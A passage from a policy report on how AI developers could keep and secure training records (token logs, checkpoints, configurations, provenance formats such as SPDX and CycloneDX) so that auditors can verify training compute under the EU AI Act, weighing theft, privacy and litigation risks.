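| Tokens from 30 hour-long segments | About 1.2 TB | Lets the auditor re-run those segments |
| All tokens | About 62 TB | Lets the auditor re-run any segment |

Even the full token sequence takes up less space than 13 checkpoints, so storage is a poor reason for deleting it. Berghoff left the data out of his estimate because he assumed developers keep it anyway. But they may not be able to keep text under an expiring licence or personal data that someone has asked them to delete. If a document is missing, the auditor can't repeat its batch exactly.

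Keeping only samples of the training data is a reasonable compromise if the developer keeps the order and hashes of the data for the whole run. The auditor can then re-run the sampled segments and still count the documents in the rest. The samples must be the data for randomly chosen segments, because segments chosen by the developer would prove little.

The auditor also needs the software and the settings from each restart. A saved random seed may not be enough. Srivastava and colleagues found that a standard random number function gave different results for long inputs even with the same seed, and they had to write a replacement.

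Hardware could become the main obstacle after a few years. A container image preserves the software, but an auditor in 2036 may have no H100s to run it on. The developer can reduce this problem by having someone re-run a few segments soon after training and filing the signed results. The logs and hashes can still be read without the original chips.

### Whether reinforcement-learning runs can be repeated

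In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data, so the auditor has to consider the updates and the sampling separately. Srivastava and colleagues object that the 2023 method by Choi and colleagues covers only supervised learning, where the data exists before training starts.

The weight updates are easier to re-run. If the developer saved the model's answers, their scores and the order in which it used them, an auditor can feed them in like any other batch and compare the resulting weights with the saved checkpoint. In Beam's reinforcement learning, though, this would check only 16 to 20 percent of the GPU time, because most of the GPUs were generating answers.

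Repeating the sampling means getting the model to write the same answers again. The model picks each token partly at random, and a tiny difference in the arithmetic can change one token and lead to a completely different answer. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that outputs differ mainly because the number of requests a server handles at once varies. Its corrected software gave identical outputs 1,000 times in a row on a model with 8 billion parameters, with a throughput penalty of about 61 percent. Another team reduced the penalty to about 34 percent and made a complete reinforcement-learning process reproducible.

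Even at the lower figure, a developer would need about 50% more sampling GPUs to finish in the same time. It might accept that for reasons other than auditing. The programs that sample answers and the programs that train on them often calculate different probabilities for the same text, which can harm the training. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) traces one remaining cause to the number of GPUs that share the model, and presents software that makes the results of both programs identical bit for bit.

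Without such software, an auditor could run a saved answer through the saved weights to check whether the model would likely have written it. This takes one forward pass over the text. The check could reveal that a different model wrote the answer, but it could not detect modest changes to the text.

During a long task, a model may search the web or run a program, and the same request may get a different response a year later. The developer has to save each response so that the auditor can supply it again. The developer also has to save the weights of any judge model and record which version of the trained model wrote each answer.

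These checks can't detect answers that the developer discarded without logging, although the compute used to generate them can count towards the EU's cumulative total. An auditor could reproduce every saved answer exactly and still miss most of the sampling. Token counts from the sampling servers and the ledger of GPU-hours are better evidence of that compute.

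## Machine-readable formats for training records

An auditor must work out what a developer's files mean before re-running a segment or adding up a ledger. A machine-readable format makes this easier by fixing the name, unit and meaning of each entry, so the same software can read records from any company that uses the format.

These formats describe provenance and lineage. Provenance is information about what produced a file, such as the job, code, data and machines. Lineage is the chain of earlier models and datasets that the file came from and later ones made from it. In a compute audit, auditors use provenance to find the chip-hours and tokens for one training stage, and lineage to identify which other stages and models belong in the total.

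Suppose three developers each train a model on 8,192 GPUs for 900 hours. The first logs `gpu_hours = 7372800`, the second `gpu_time = 26542080000` and the third `node_hours = 921600`. All three entries are correct, because the second is in seconds and the third counts servers with eight GPUs each. An auditor could ask the companies' engineers about the units this year, but by 2036 there may be nobody who remembers, and the program that wrote the files may have shut down, as Neptune's tracker did.

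Lineage often crosses company boundaries too. Ojewale and colleagues point out that no single organisation controls the whole development of a language model. They want companies to use shared identifiers and event descriptions, so that a fine-tuning company's records can link to the original developer's.

### What each format describes

The most general format is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV describes entities (such as a file), activities (such as a training job), agents (such as a company) and the links between them. A PROV record could show that a job used a dataset and generated a set of weights, and that a second job derived new weights from that set. PROV can express any lineage, but it has no terms specific to AI.

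OpenLineage, a Linux Foundation project, is a format for recording the activity of data pipelines, the series of jobs that collect, filter and convert data. Each job sends an event when it starts, finishes or fails, and the events list the datasets it read and wrote. An auditor could use these events to trace generated text from the servers that produced it to the training run that used it.

in-toto, a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, produces a signed record of each step in making a piece of software, with hashes of the files that went in and came out. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) builds on it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains SLSA, which defines a standard statement of how a build system made a file and grades how hard that statement is to forge. A developer could treat a training run as a build and describe it this way. OpenSSF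 also has a format for signing models, which shows who signed a set of weights and whether the files have changed since.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains Croissant, a format for describing datasets. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, licence and structure so that a training program can load it. It does not record how many times a training run went through the data.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software, mainly so that companies can find the ones with known security flaws. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets to the list. SPDX and CycloneDX are the main formats for both.

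- SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a Linux Foundation project. Version 3.0.1, published as SPDX (2024), covers AI models, datasets and software builds. ISO/IEC has a draft international standard, DIS 5962, with the version 3 structure.
- CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The standards body Ecma International publishes it as ECMA-424, and the second edition, Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), appeared in December.

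### Do they have fields for compute?

The table shows whether each format has a standard field for accelerator type, accelerator-hours, utilisation, tokens processed or total FLOP. A field counts only if the format defines its name and meaning, so free text and custom entries don't count.

| Format | Accelerator type | Accelerator-hours | Utilisation | Tokens processed | Total FLOP | Closest standard field |
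|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | No | No | No | No | No | Start and end of an activity |
| in-toto link record | No | No | No | No | No | Hashes of input and output files |
| SLSA provenance, version 1 | No | No | No | No | No | Start and finish of the build |
| OpenSSF model signing | No | No | No | No | No | Hashes of the model's files |
| Croissant 1.0 | No | No | No | No | No | Size of each file |
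| OpenLineage | No | No | No | No | No | Times of a job's events |
| SPDX 3.0.1 | No | No | No | No | No | Energy used in training |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Indirectly, as a listed device | No | No | No | No | Energy used in training; start and end of each task |

No machine-readable format has standard fields for a compute declaration or the figures behind one. The formats' designers wanted to find insecure components, check licences and trace data, none of which requires counting operations. The EU's Model Documentation Form has fields for hardware days and operations, but it is a form for people to fill in.

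Energy is the nearest substitute. SPDX has a field for the energy used in training, *trainingEnergyConsumption*, and CycloneDX has one that also records the stage of work. Either could hold the energy figure that the AI Act already requires. An auditor could convert that figure into a rough compute figure, but would need to know the type of chip. The 4.4 gigawatt-hours in the sample record below would be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s running as Meta's did, and about 5 × 10^24 on older A100s.

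Both bill-of-materials formats also let a developer add its own entries. SPDX's *hyperparameter* describes a list of names and values meant for settings such as the learning rate and batch size, to which a developer could add token counts. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* documents an early version of the AI section that has an optional free-text field for information about training.

A file can also pass SPDX's checks with no energy figure, settings or training information. The two conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* require only that each AI package have exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence, meaning the licence that a reviewer decided applies.

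CycloneDX has more that an auditor could use. Its "formulation" section describes how a component was made, and the specification gives AI model training as an example. A developer can divide the work into tasks and record each task's inputs, outputs, and start and end times. The "pedigree" section lists a component's ancestors and descendants. Each ancestor is a full component entry, so it can include its own training records.

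The format also lets the author state how complete a list is and record which person, tool or process supplied a value. Neither entry proves anything, but an investigator could hold a developer to a claim that its list of training jobs was complete. Under the specification, software that finds several versions of a record should use the most recent one. Following that instruction would mislead an auditor, who also needs the earlier versions.

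### A sample record

The sample describes the training run from the discussion of hashes. That run had eight scheduler entries and used 8,192 H100s for 900 hours at 40 percent of peak. The sample assumes that the model was dense, had 175 billion parameters and processed 10 trillion tokens, and that the chips drew 600 watts on average.

| Entry | Value | CycloneDX 1.7 field |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Example-175B, 1.0 | `name`, `version` |
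| Hash of the weights | SHA-256 value | `hashes` |
| Training data | Reference to the dataset | `datasets` |
| Start and end of each job | Eight pairs of times, 900 hours in all | `timeStart`, `timeEnd` |
| Energy used in training | 4.4 million kWh | `activityEnergyCost` |
| Type of chip | Nvidia H100 | A device entry that each task refers to |
| Number of chips | 8,192 | **Invented** |
| Accelerator-hours | 7,372,800 | **Invented** |
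| Number format | 16-bit | **Invented** |
| Utilisation | 40 percent of 16-bit peak | **Invented** |
| Active parameters per token | 175 billion | **Invented** |
| Tokens processed, with repeats | 10 trillion | **Invented** |
| Training compute | 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP | **Invented** |

With only the standard fields, an investigator would know the chip type, the hours and the energy. Estimating compute from the energy gives about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would wrongly place the training run below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

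With the invented fields, either compute formula gives 1.05 × 10^25. But each developer would choose its own names for these fields, because CycloneDX stores custom entries as name-value pairs and doesn't define what they mean. One company could write `acceleratorHours` and another `gpu_time`, and both files would be valid. The files would share a format, but the auditor would have the same problem as with the three logs at the start of this section.

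### Recording a run from outside the developer's code

A bill of materials is usually the developer's own account. Vandendriessche and colleagues point out that software which writes AIBOMs from a published model's page also relies on that account, because it never observes the training. Their prototype platform, AIBoMGen, avoids this by running the training itself in an isolated container, which users can reach only through a restricted interface. It hashes every input and output file and puts the hashes in a signed in-toto record. It then writes and signs a CycloneDX file that refers to this record.

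Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures, or submit a file to see whether its hash matches. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to all the files it had recorded.

Writing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. That added 3 percent to a 13-second training job and less than 0.2 percent to one of almost four minutes. These were tiny jobs on a single consumer GPU, so the measurements are a poor guide to a frontier run, where writing the record would take longer because hashing time grows with file size. Hashing a single large checkpoint can take most of a day.

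The guarantee depends on trusting the platform's operator, which holds the single signing key and alone can write to the storage. It also assumes that nobody steals the key, breaks out of the container or finds a flaw in the interface. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave unknown software flaws and back doors out of their analysis. They suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. Such an agency would suit an audit better than a cloud company that has invested in the developer.

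Other projects rely on hardware instead. Atlas, for example, records training inside Intel's trusted execution environment and writes to a ledger that nobody can edit undetected. Hardware protection might eventually let developers run their own code, which AIBoMGen forbids. But the user then has to trust the chip's protections, and researchers have broken some of these.

AIBoMGen's main weakness for a compute audit is that it covers one training job at a time. It doesn't yet link the record of a fine-tuned model to the record of the model it started from, although Vandendriessche and colleagues propose this as future work. An auditor would have to match the hashes by hand to calculate a model's cumulative compute.

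### What the standards bodies cover

ISO/IEC 24970 covers the logging of events while an AI system is in use. It could help standardise a record of when a hiring tool rejected an applicant, but it isn't a format for recording the GPU-hours used to train the tool's underlying model.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes harmonised standards for the AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) described the committee's work as still in progress. The paper's checks for high-risk systems include tamper-evident logs, but these record the system's actions and decisions rather than its training.

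The AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so the Commission could ask for one on training records. Such a standard would carry more legal weight than the Code of Practice.

The closest official text to a training record is the list of minimum elements for an AI SBOM that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) agreed in May. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries published it in collaboration with the European Commission. The list is voluntary and leaves the choice of data format open.

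The list includes an element for a model's training properties, but most of its other elements describe the finished system. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the infrastructure part covers what the system needs to operate, with a link to a list of hardware components if one exists. That hardware list may omit the chips that trained the model, since they may be in another building and the company that operates the system may never have used them.

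Under lineage, the G7 asks for information about predecessor models, including those "used for distillation or finetuning". The EU's rules for counting compute treat distillation and finetuning differently, so an AIBOM that names a predecessor but does not record how the developer used it could leave 8 × 10^24 FLOP of the compute total in doubt.

Some of the group's smaller rules would work well for compute. An author who doesn't know a version number should say so, which lets a reader tell an unknown value from an overlooked one. The author also states when in the software's life it made the record. A compute figure needs the same label, because EU providers estimate their compute before a large run and can measure it afterwards.

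### Mandating a format now or waiting

Regulators have a good reason to wait because both bill-of-materials formats are changing. The SPDX project published the first release candidate of version 3.1 for testing in January 2026. The CycloneDX project announced version 2.0 for the autumn and expects Ecma to approve it in December.

It is unclear whether SPDX 3.1 will be enough for auditing training compute. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists new sections for hardware, services and operations, and an AI section with better support for the EU AI Act. The services section covers records of resource consumption, so a cloud company might be able to use it to record GPU-hours. The hardware section could help an auditor list a developer's chips, since SPDX gives the example of registering each device with its batch number. But Bennet doesn't mention a field for training compute.

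The CycloneDX 2.0 announcement doesn't mention a field for training compute, although the format will be able to record where a product's materials were mined and smelted. Version 2.0 will also let a supplier and an independent auditor each record a conclusion in the same file, with their names and evidence. This would be useful for audits because one record could hold both a declared compute figure and a recalculated one.

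Companies might also adopt a common format without a law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes growing discussion of AIBOMs among standards bodies, government agencies and supply-chain tool vendors. AIBOMs aren't yet widely used, however. Vandendriessche and colleagues attribute this to limited awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping records up to date, and cite a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar with SBOMs. They also mention the argument that mandates could make the costs and benefits clearer.

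The case for keeping training records now is stronger than the case for waiting for CycloneDX 2.0. An auditor in 2030 can convert a badly formatted token log but can't recover one that the developer never kept, and waiting would not help preserve records of runs that end before the standard is released.

Regulators could publish a short list of required fields with fixed names and units, and accept them in any format with a public specification. The list could be the invented entries in the sample record, plus the chip type and the identity of the starting weights. Each training stage could have separate values, each labeled as measured, estimated or unknown. Both SPDX and CycloneDX could carry these fields today as custom entries, and converting a dozen values from one format to another is easy. Accepting multiple formats would also avoid the SEC's mistake of writing a rule around optical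 disks.

Changes to the counting rules could make some required fields obsolete. The FLOP total is vulnerable because it depends on what the rules exclude. Tokens, chip-hours and active parameters are much less affected because they are inputs to any version of the count. A regulator could therefore keep the inputs as the permanent record and recalculate the total when the rules change.

A required format would also make false records look tidier, since a valid file can still contain invented numbers. Developers should therefore keep the original logs and include a hash of each one in the standard file. The originals would also help auditors catch honest conversion errors, such as a program assuming the wrong number of GPUs per server when it converts the third developer's log.

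## The security and privacy risks of keeping training records

Most training records are cheap to store, but developers have other reasons to delete them. Thieves can steal whatever a company keeps, and opponents in a lawsuit can demand it. Privacy law may also require the company to erase some of it. These reasons are strong for checkpoints and training text, but much weaker for the logs an auditor needs to count compute.

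### A kept checkpoint is a usable model

A checkpoint contains the model's weights, so anyone who steals one can run the model if they also have its architecture and enough computing power. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND (2024) estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer can't monitor or restrict how the thief uses the model. A checkpoint saved before fine-tuning can be worse in one way, because the developer hasn't yet trained it to refuse harmful requests.

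RAND warns that extra copies of a model's weights are a particular problem, because thieves can steal a less secure copy even if the model is well protected elsewhere. It sets out five levels of security. The second already calls for developers to gather all copies on a few monitored systems with restricted access. The third, meant to stop criminal groups and rogue employees, adds dedicated devices and requires more than one person to approve sensitive access. At the fifth, weights that aren't in production use stay on a completely isolated network. RAND considered the fifth level unachievable in 2024.

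RAND also cites policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, which set safety requirements, including security, based on a model's capabilities and risks. Such policies should require the same protection for an archived checkpoint as for the live model, since stealing either does similar harm.

The risk of theft from keeping 1,296 hourly checkpoints depends less on the number of files than on how many systems hold them, how many people can reach them and how long they are kept. If thieves have a 1 percent chance of breaking into an archive in any year, they have a 2 percent chance over two years and a 9.6 percent chance over ten. But the model is most valuable in its early years, so even a short retention period carries much of the expected harm.

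An archive is easier to isolate than the copy that answers customers, because hardly anyone needs to read it. The developer could limit how fast data can leave. At 1 MB per second, copying the weights of Llama 3 405B in 16-bit format would take more than nine days:

405 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 810 GB

Hourly averages of 20 readings per GPU from a 54-day run on 16,384 GPUs take up 3.4 GB, which would pass through the same connection in under an hour. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, and some thought they would severely disrupt legitimate work. That objection is weaker for an archive. The auditor would have to re-run training segments on machines inside the isolated network, because taking the checkpoints elsewhere would create the extra copy that RAND warns about.

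Theft is much less of a concern if the developer has already published the weights. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model, so Meta could keep Llama 3 checkpoints with little added risk. Keeping checkpoints of a closed model adds more risk, so its developer needs a reason to keep each one. Counting compute doesn't require them, because the configuration and token log are enough.

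### What the logs reveal

A competitor could learn how to build a model from its training logs, even though the logs can't be used to run it. The configuration shows the architecture and the learning rate, which may have taken months of experiments to choose. A competitor could also learn the size of the cluster from the scheduler entries or from a ledger of chip-hours.

RAND considers architecture harder to protect than weights because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many employees need to know it. This weakens the case against keeping the configuration, since a rival who hires one of those engineers may not need the archive. However, RAND designed its security levels for weights, and they don't cover the protection of architecture, code or training data.

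An auditor also doesn't need everything in the developer's full logs. The token log can leave out how much of the text was mathematics and which websites it came from. The developer can keep those details in a separate file that fewer people can read and that it deletes sooner.

Job scripts and tracker files sometimes contain passwords or access keys, and RAND describes stolen credentials as one of the routes to model weights. Removing a key from an archived script changes the script's hash, so an auditor might suspect tampering. It is better to revoke the key and leave the script unchanged.

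Much of this information loses its value with time. The size of a developer's cluster is sensitive while the developer is training its next model, but much less so after release, when competitors can test the model themselves. An investigator who reads the records three years later would usually see business secrets that are out of date.

### Personal data in training records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, a rule called storage limitation. People can also ask a company to erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it. Text from the web contains names, opinions and medical details, so keeping all of a model's training text for ten years would be hard to defend.

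A checkpoint may contain personal data too, because models memorise some of their training text. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, advised them to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Varytimidou, a data protection lawyer, quotes the EDPB's view that models trained with personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the authorities should consider how likely it is that somebody could extract the data. A developer can't assume that deleting the training text and keeping the weights ends its data protection duties.

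The opinion also covers developers that broke the GDPR during training. According to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by another law firm, authorities might order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset, or to retrain the model. The developer could still keep token counts and GPU-hours, because they contain no information about any person in the text. But nobody could re-execute the affected segments, and a retrained model would need its own compute records.

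A statutory duty to keep records would resolve some of the conflict. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data when a legal obligation makes it necessary, and the right to erasure doesn't apply to that processing. The obligation has to come from EU or member state law. The AI Act doesn't require providers to keep source records, and a promise under the voluntary Code of Practice isn't a legal obligation.

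Until the law changes, a developer would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, another legal basis in the GDPR. It would have to weigh its need for the records against the interests of the people in them, who could object. Varytimidou reports that the EDPB accepts legitimate interests as a possible basis for training models, but storing the text for auditors is a different purpose and would need its own justification.

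The table assumes a law that requires providers to keep records from which an auditor can recalculate training compute. Even that legal duty would cover only the data that a provider needs to fulfil it.

| Record | Personal data in it | Would the duty cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip readings, token counts, configuration | Normally none | The GDPR would rarely apply |
| Scheduler entries | Accounts of the staff who started jobs | Yes, though codes could replace names |
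| Order and hashes of training documents | Little, unless somebody can link a hash to a person | Probably |
| Text from segments chosen for re-running | Whatever the documents contain | Only if the law requires re-running |
| All training text | The same, in far larger amounts | Unlikely |
| Customers' prompts and the answers | Often very private | Unlikely, because token counts are enough |

If a developer keeps text samples without such a law, erasure requests can gradually spoil them. With Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens and an average of 1,000 tokens per document, one hour of training covers about 0.06 percent of the documents. Suppose the developer kept 30 one-hour segments and then erased 1,000 documents from random places in the dataset. The chance that a given segment lost none of its text is:

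(1 − 0.000615)^1000 ≈ 54 percent

About 16 of the 30 segments would still be complete. After 10,000 erasures, probably none would be. An auditor who accepts small differences could perhaps still use a segment missing one of its roughly 9.6 million documents, but an auditor who requires identical weights could not.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

Company lawyers often favour short retention periods because an opponent in a lawsuit can't demand a record that no longer exists. A copyright case against OpenAI tests this reasoning, although the records at issue are conversations with users, not records of training compute.

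The New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI over the use of their articles to train its models. In January 2025, they asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all of ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. Months later, it still hadn't told her whether it would set those logs aside without a court order.

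On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This included conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete. The order applied only from then on, so it couldn't restore logs that OpenAI had already deleted.

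OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days. She thought it too early to weigh the burden against the value of the evidence, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein also refused to change the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he reasoned the court could infer that some users delete conversations because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. In August, the court approved a plan for OpenAI to sample conversations that users had marked for deletion, according to MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025).

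The two sides then negotiated an end to the order. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general preservation duty on 26 September, after 136 days, though the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York did not approve it until 9 October. The agreement has three main terms.

- OpenAI must keep the logs it had already set aside.
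- It doesn't have to keep logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.
- It must go on preserving the logs of accounts linked to a list of web domains, most of them news sites, wherever the requests come from.

Maatman and colleagues attribute the European exception to privacy compliance. A US court order isn't by itself a legal obligation under the GDPR, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on that basis to keep European users' deleted conversations.

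The parties also disputed how many logs OpenAI had to hand over. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, reports that the news organisations asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Judge Wang rejected this in November, and Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had to produce all 20 million, because even unrelated conversations could show whether ChatGPT competes with the original articles. The law firm gives 20 million as 0.5 percent of OpenAI's logs but also puts the total in the tens of billions. These figures conflict, since 20 million is 0.5 percent of 4 billion.

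Judge Stein accepted that users had a real interest in privacy, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order on the evidence were enough to safeguard it. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal.

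In July, the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their content (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The sanctions could prevent it from relying on the 20 million conversations in its defence.

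The case gives some support for short retention periods, because OpenAI had to hand over records that it could once have deleted freely. But OpenAI's deletions also led to a request for sanctions and a much broader order than the court had been willing to make in January. In the United States, a company has to stop deleting relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so a short retention period offers little protection when the dispute comes early.

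Maatman and colleagues, who advise companies, tell them to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products, and to track the cost of preservation so that they can negotiate an end to it. They don't recommend shorter retention periods. Companies need to be able to pause the deletion of training records in the same way. Prometheus deletes chip readings after 15 days by default, so if a preservation order takes a week to reach the right engineer, the company loses a week of evidence.

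Compute records would also have been of little use to the news organisations, because a GPU-hour total doesn't show whose articles a model learned from. A list of training documents would have been far more useful to them, so developers have a stronger legal reason to worry about keeping that list than about keeping a token log.

### The files Anthropic agreed to destroy

A settlement can require a company to destroy files instead of preserving them. Authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) set up a $1.5 billion fund and settles claims that include the "retention" of the books, so storing the files was part of the dispute.

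The Authors Guild says Anthropic must destroy the original files and any copies made from them, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence. Courthouse News gives the deadline as 30 days after the final judgment. The court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, but Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three notices of appeal since then. Two concern lawyers' fees. In the third, an author disputes the exclusion of some books and the size of the payments. That appeal could delay the payments, and it isn't clear whether it would also delay the destruction.

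The settlement doesn't affect the models. One author asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to make Anthropic delete them, but the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) rejected the request as beyond the scope of the settlement. Anthropic says the two libraries were not in the training data of any large language model it has released commercially. If that is right, destroying the files won't affect an audit of those models.

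The terms would matter more for a developer that had trained a released model on such files. Tokenised text is probably a copy, since software can turn the tokens back into words, so the developer would have to destroy the training batches too, and an auditor could no longer re-run the steps that used them. The terms as reported wouldn't stop the developer from keeping the batches' token counts and the documents' hashes, which aren't copies of any book.

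### Ways to reduce the risk

A developer can keep a hash of a record and delete the record itself. This works well for text and checkpoints that the auditor may never need, especially if the developer first sets aside randomly chosen segments for re-running. It doesn't work for logs, because an auditor can't recover a token count from a hash. Logs are also small and fairly harmless, so deleting them would bring almost no benefit.

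A developer can keep the content for a fixed time by encrypting the archive and destroying the key at the end of the period. This makes every copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. Losing the key early has the same effect, and an auditor would then be unable to read the records. RAND's top security level prohibits any backup method of recovering keys, because a thief could use it too. That rule is sensible for checkpoints, but losing a token log is a greater danger than leaking it, so the developer should keep a spare key for the log.

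A developer could also split the key so that no single party controls it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to do this, called secret sharing, in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, draws the line y = 7 + 3x, and gives one point on the line to each of three parties.

- The developer keeps the point at x = 1, where y is 10.
- The regulator gets the point at x = 2, where y is 13.
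- An independent custodian gets the point at x = 3, where y is 16.

Any two parties can draw the line through their points and follow it back to x = 0, where y is 7. One party alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can have any slope. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a prime, which stops a single party from narrowing down the answer.

Splitting the key protects against both loss and theft. If each party has an independent 5 percent chance of losing its share in ten years, the chance that at least two lose theirs is:

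3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent

The same calculation applies to a thief who has a 5 percent chance of stealing each share. If the developer refuses to help open the archive, the auditor needs both the regulator and the custodian to cooperate, and the custodian may depend on the developer's fees. Two holders could also agree to open the archive without telling the third.

Depositing records with a third party prevents the developer from deleting them later. The custodian should get the logs but not the checkpoints, because a deposited checkpoint is one of the extra copies that RAND warns about. Even with logs, the custodian can shut down, as Neptune's tracker did, and the developer's opponent in a lawsuit can ask the custodian for the records directly.

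Setting different retention periods for different records may reduce these risks more than any of these techniques. The developer could keep the logs until ten years after it withdraws the model, but delete the checkpoints two years after release, once an outside auditor has re-run some segments and signed the results. The text for those segments is no longer useful without the checkpoints, so the developer should delete them together. An investigator who has doubts in the third year after release would have to rely on the logs and the auditor's signed results.

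### Which records are worth the risk

The table ranks eight kinds of record by how useful they are to a compute auditor and by how harmful a leak would be, with 1 the highest in each ranking. Both rankings are judgements based on a closed model with private training data.

| Record | Audit value | Harm if leaked | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log for each training stage | 1 | 7 | Keep longest and deposit a copy |
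| Configuration at each stage | 2 | 4 | Keep longest, encrypted with a split key |
| Token counts from sampling servers | 3 | 6 | Keep longest, without the text |
| Scheduler entries | 4 | 5 | Keep longest, with codes for staff names |
| Chip readings | 5 | 8 | Keep longest, as hourly averages if necessary |
| Checkpoints | 6 | 1 | Keep a random sample for about two years on an isolated network |
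| Training text | 7 | 3 | Keep only the text that goes with those checkpoints |
| Customers' prompts and answers | 8 | 2 | Delete within days and keep the counts |

The five compute records most useful to an auditor are also the five least harmful, and the three most harmful are the three an auditor needs least. This is mostly because training compute depends on how much text the chips processed, not on the content of the text or what the model learned from it.

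An auditor needs the configuration to calculate the active parameters, but it is also the log that a competitor would most like to read. If auditors could read it only on the developer's premises, as they could with the ledger, a later investigator would depend on the developer still having the file. Encrypting it with a split key has less of a drawback for the auditor.

The ranking also assumes that the developer hasn't falsified the logs. If an auditor suspects that the developer invented its token log, checkpoints move up to second or third place, because re-running a segment is the best test of whether the training happened as described. The auditor has to choose segments from the whole run, so the developer can't reduce the danger by keeping only early checkpoints, which are much weaker models. It also has to keep checkpoints from the last days, which are almost as valuable to a thief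 as the finished model.
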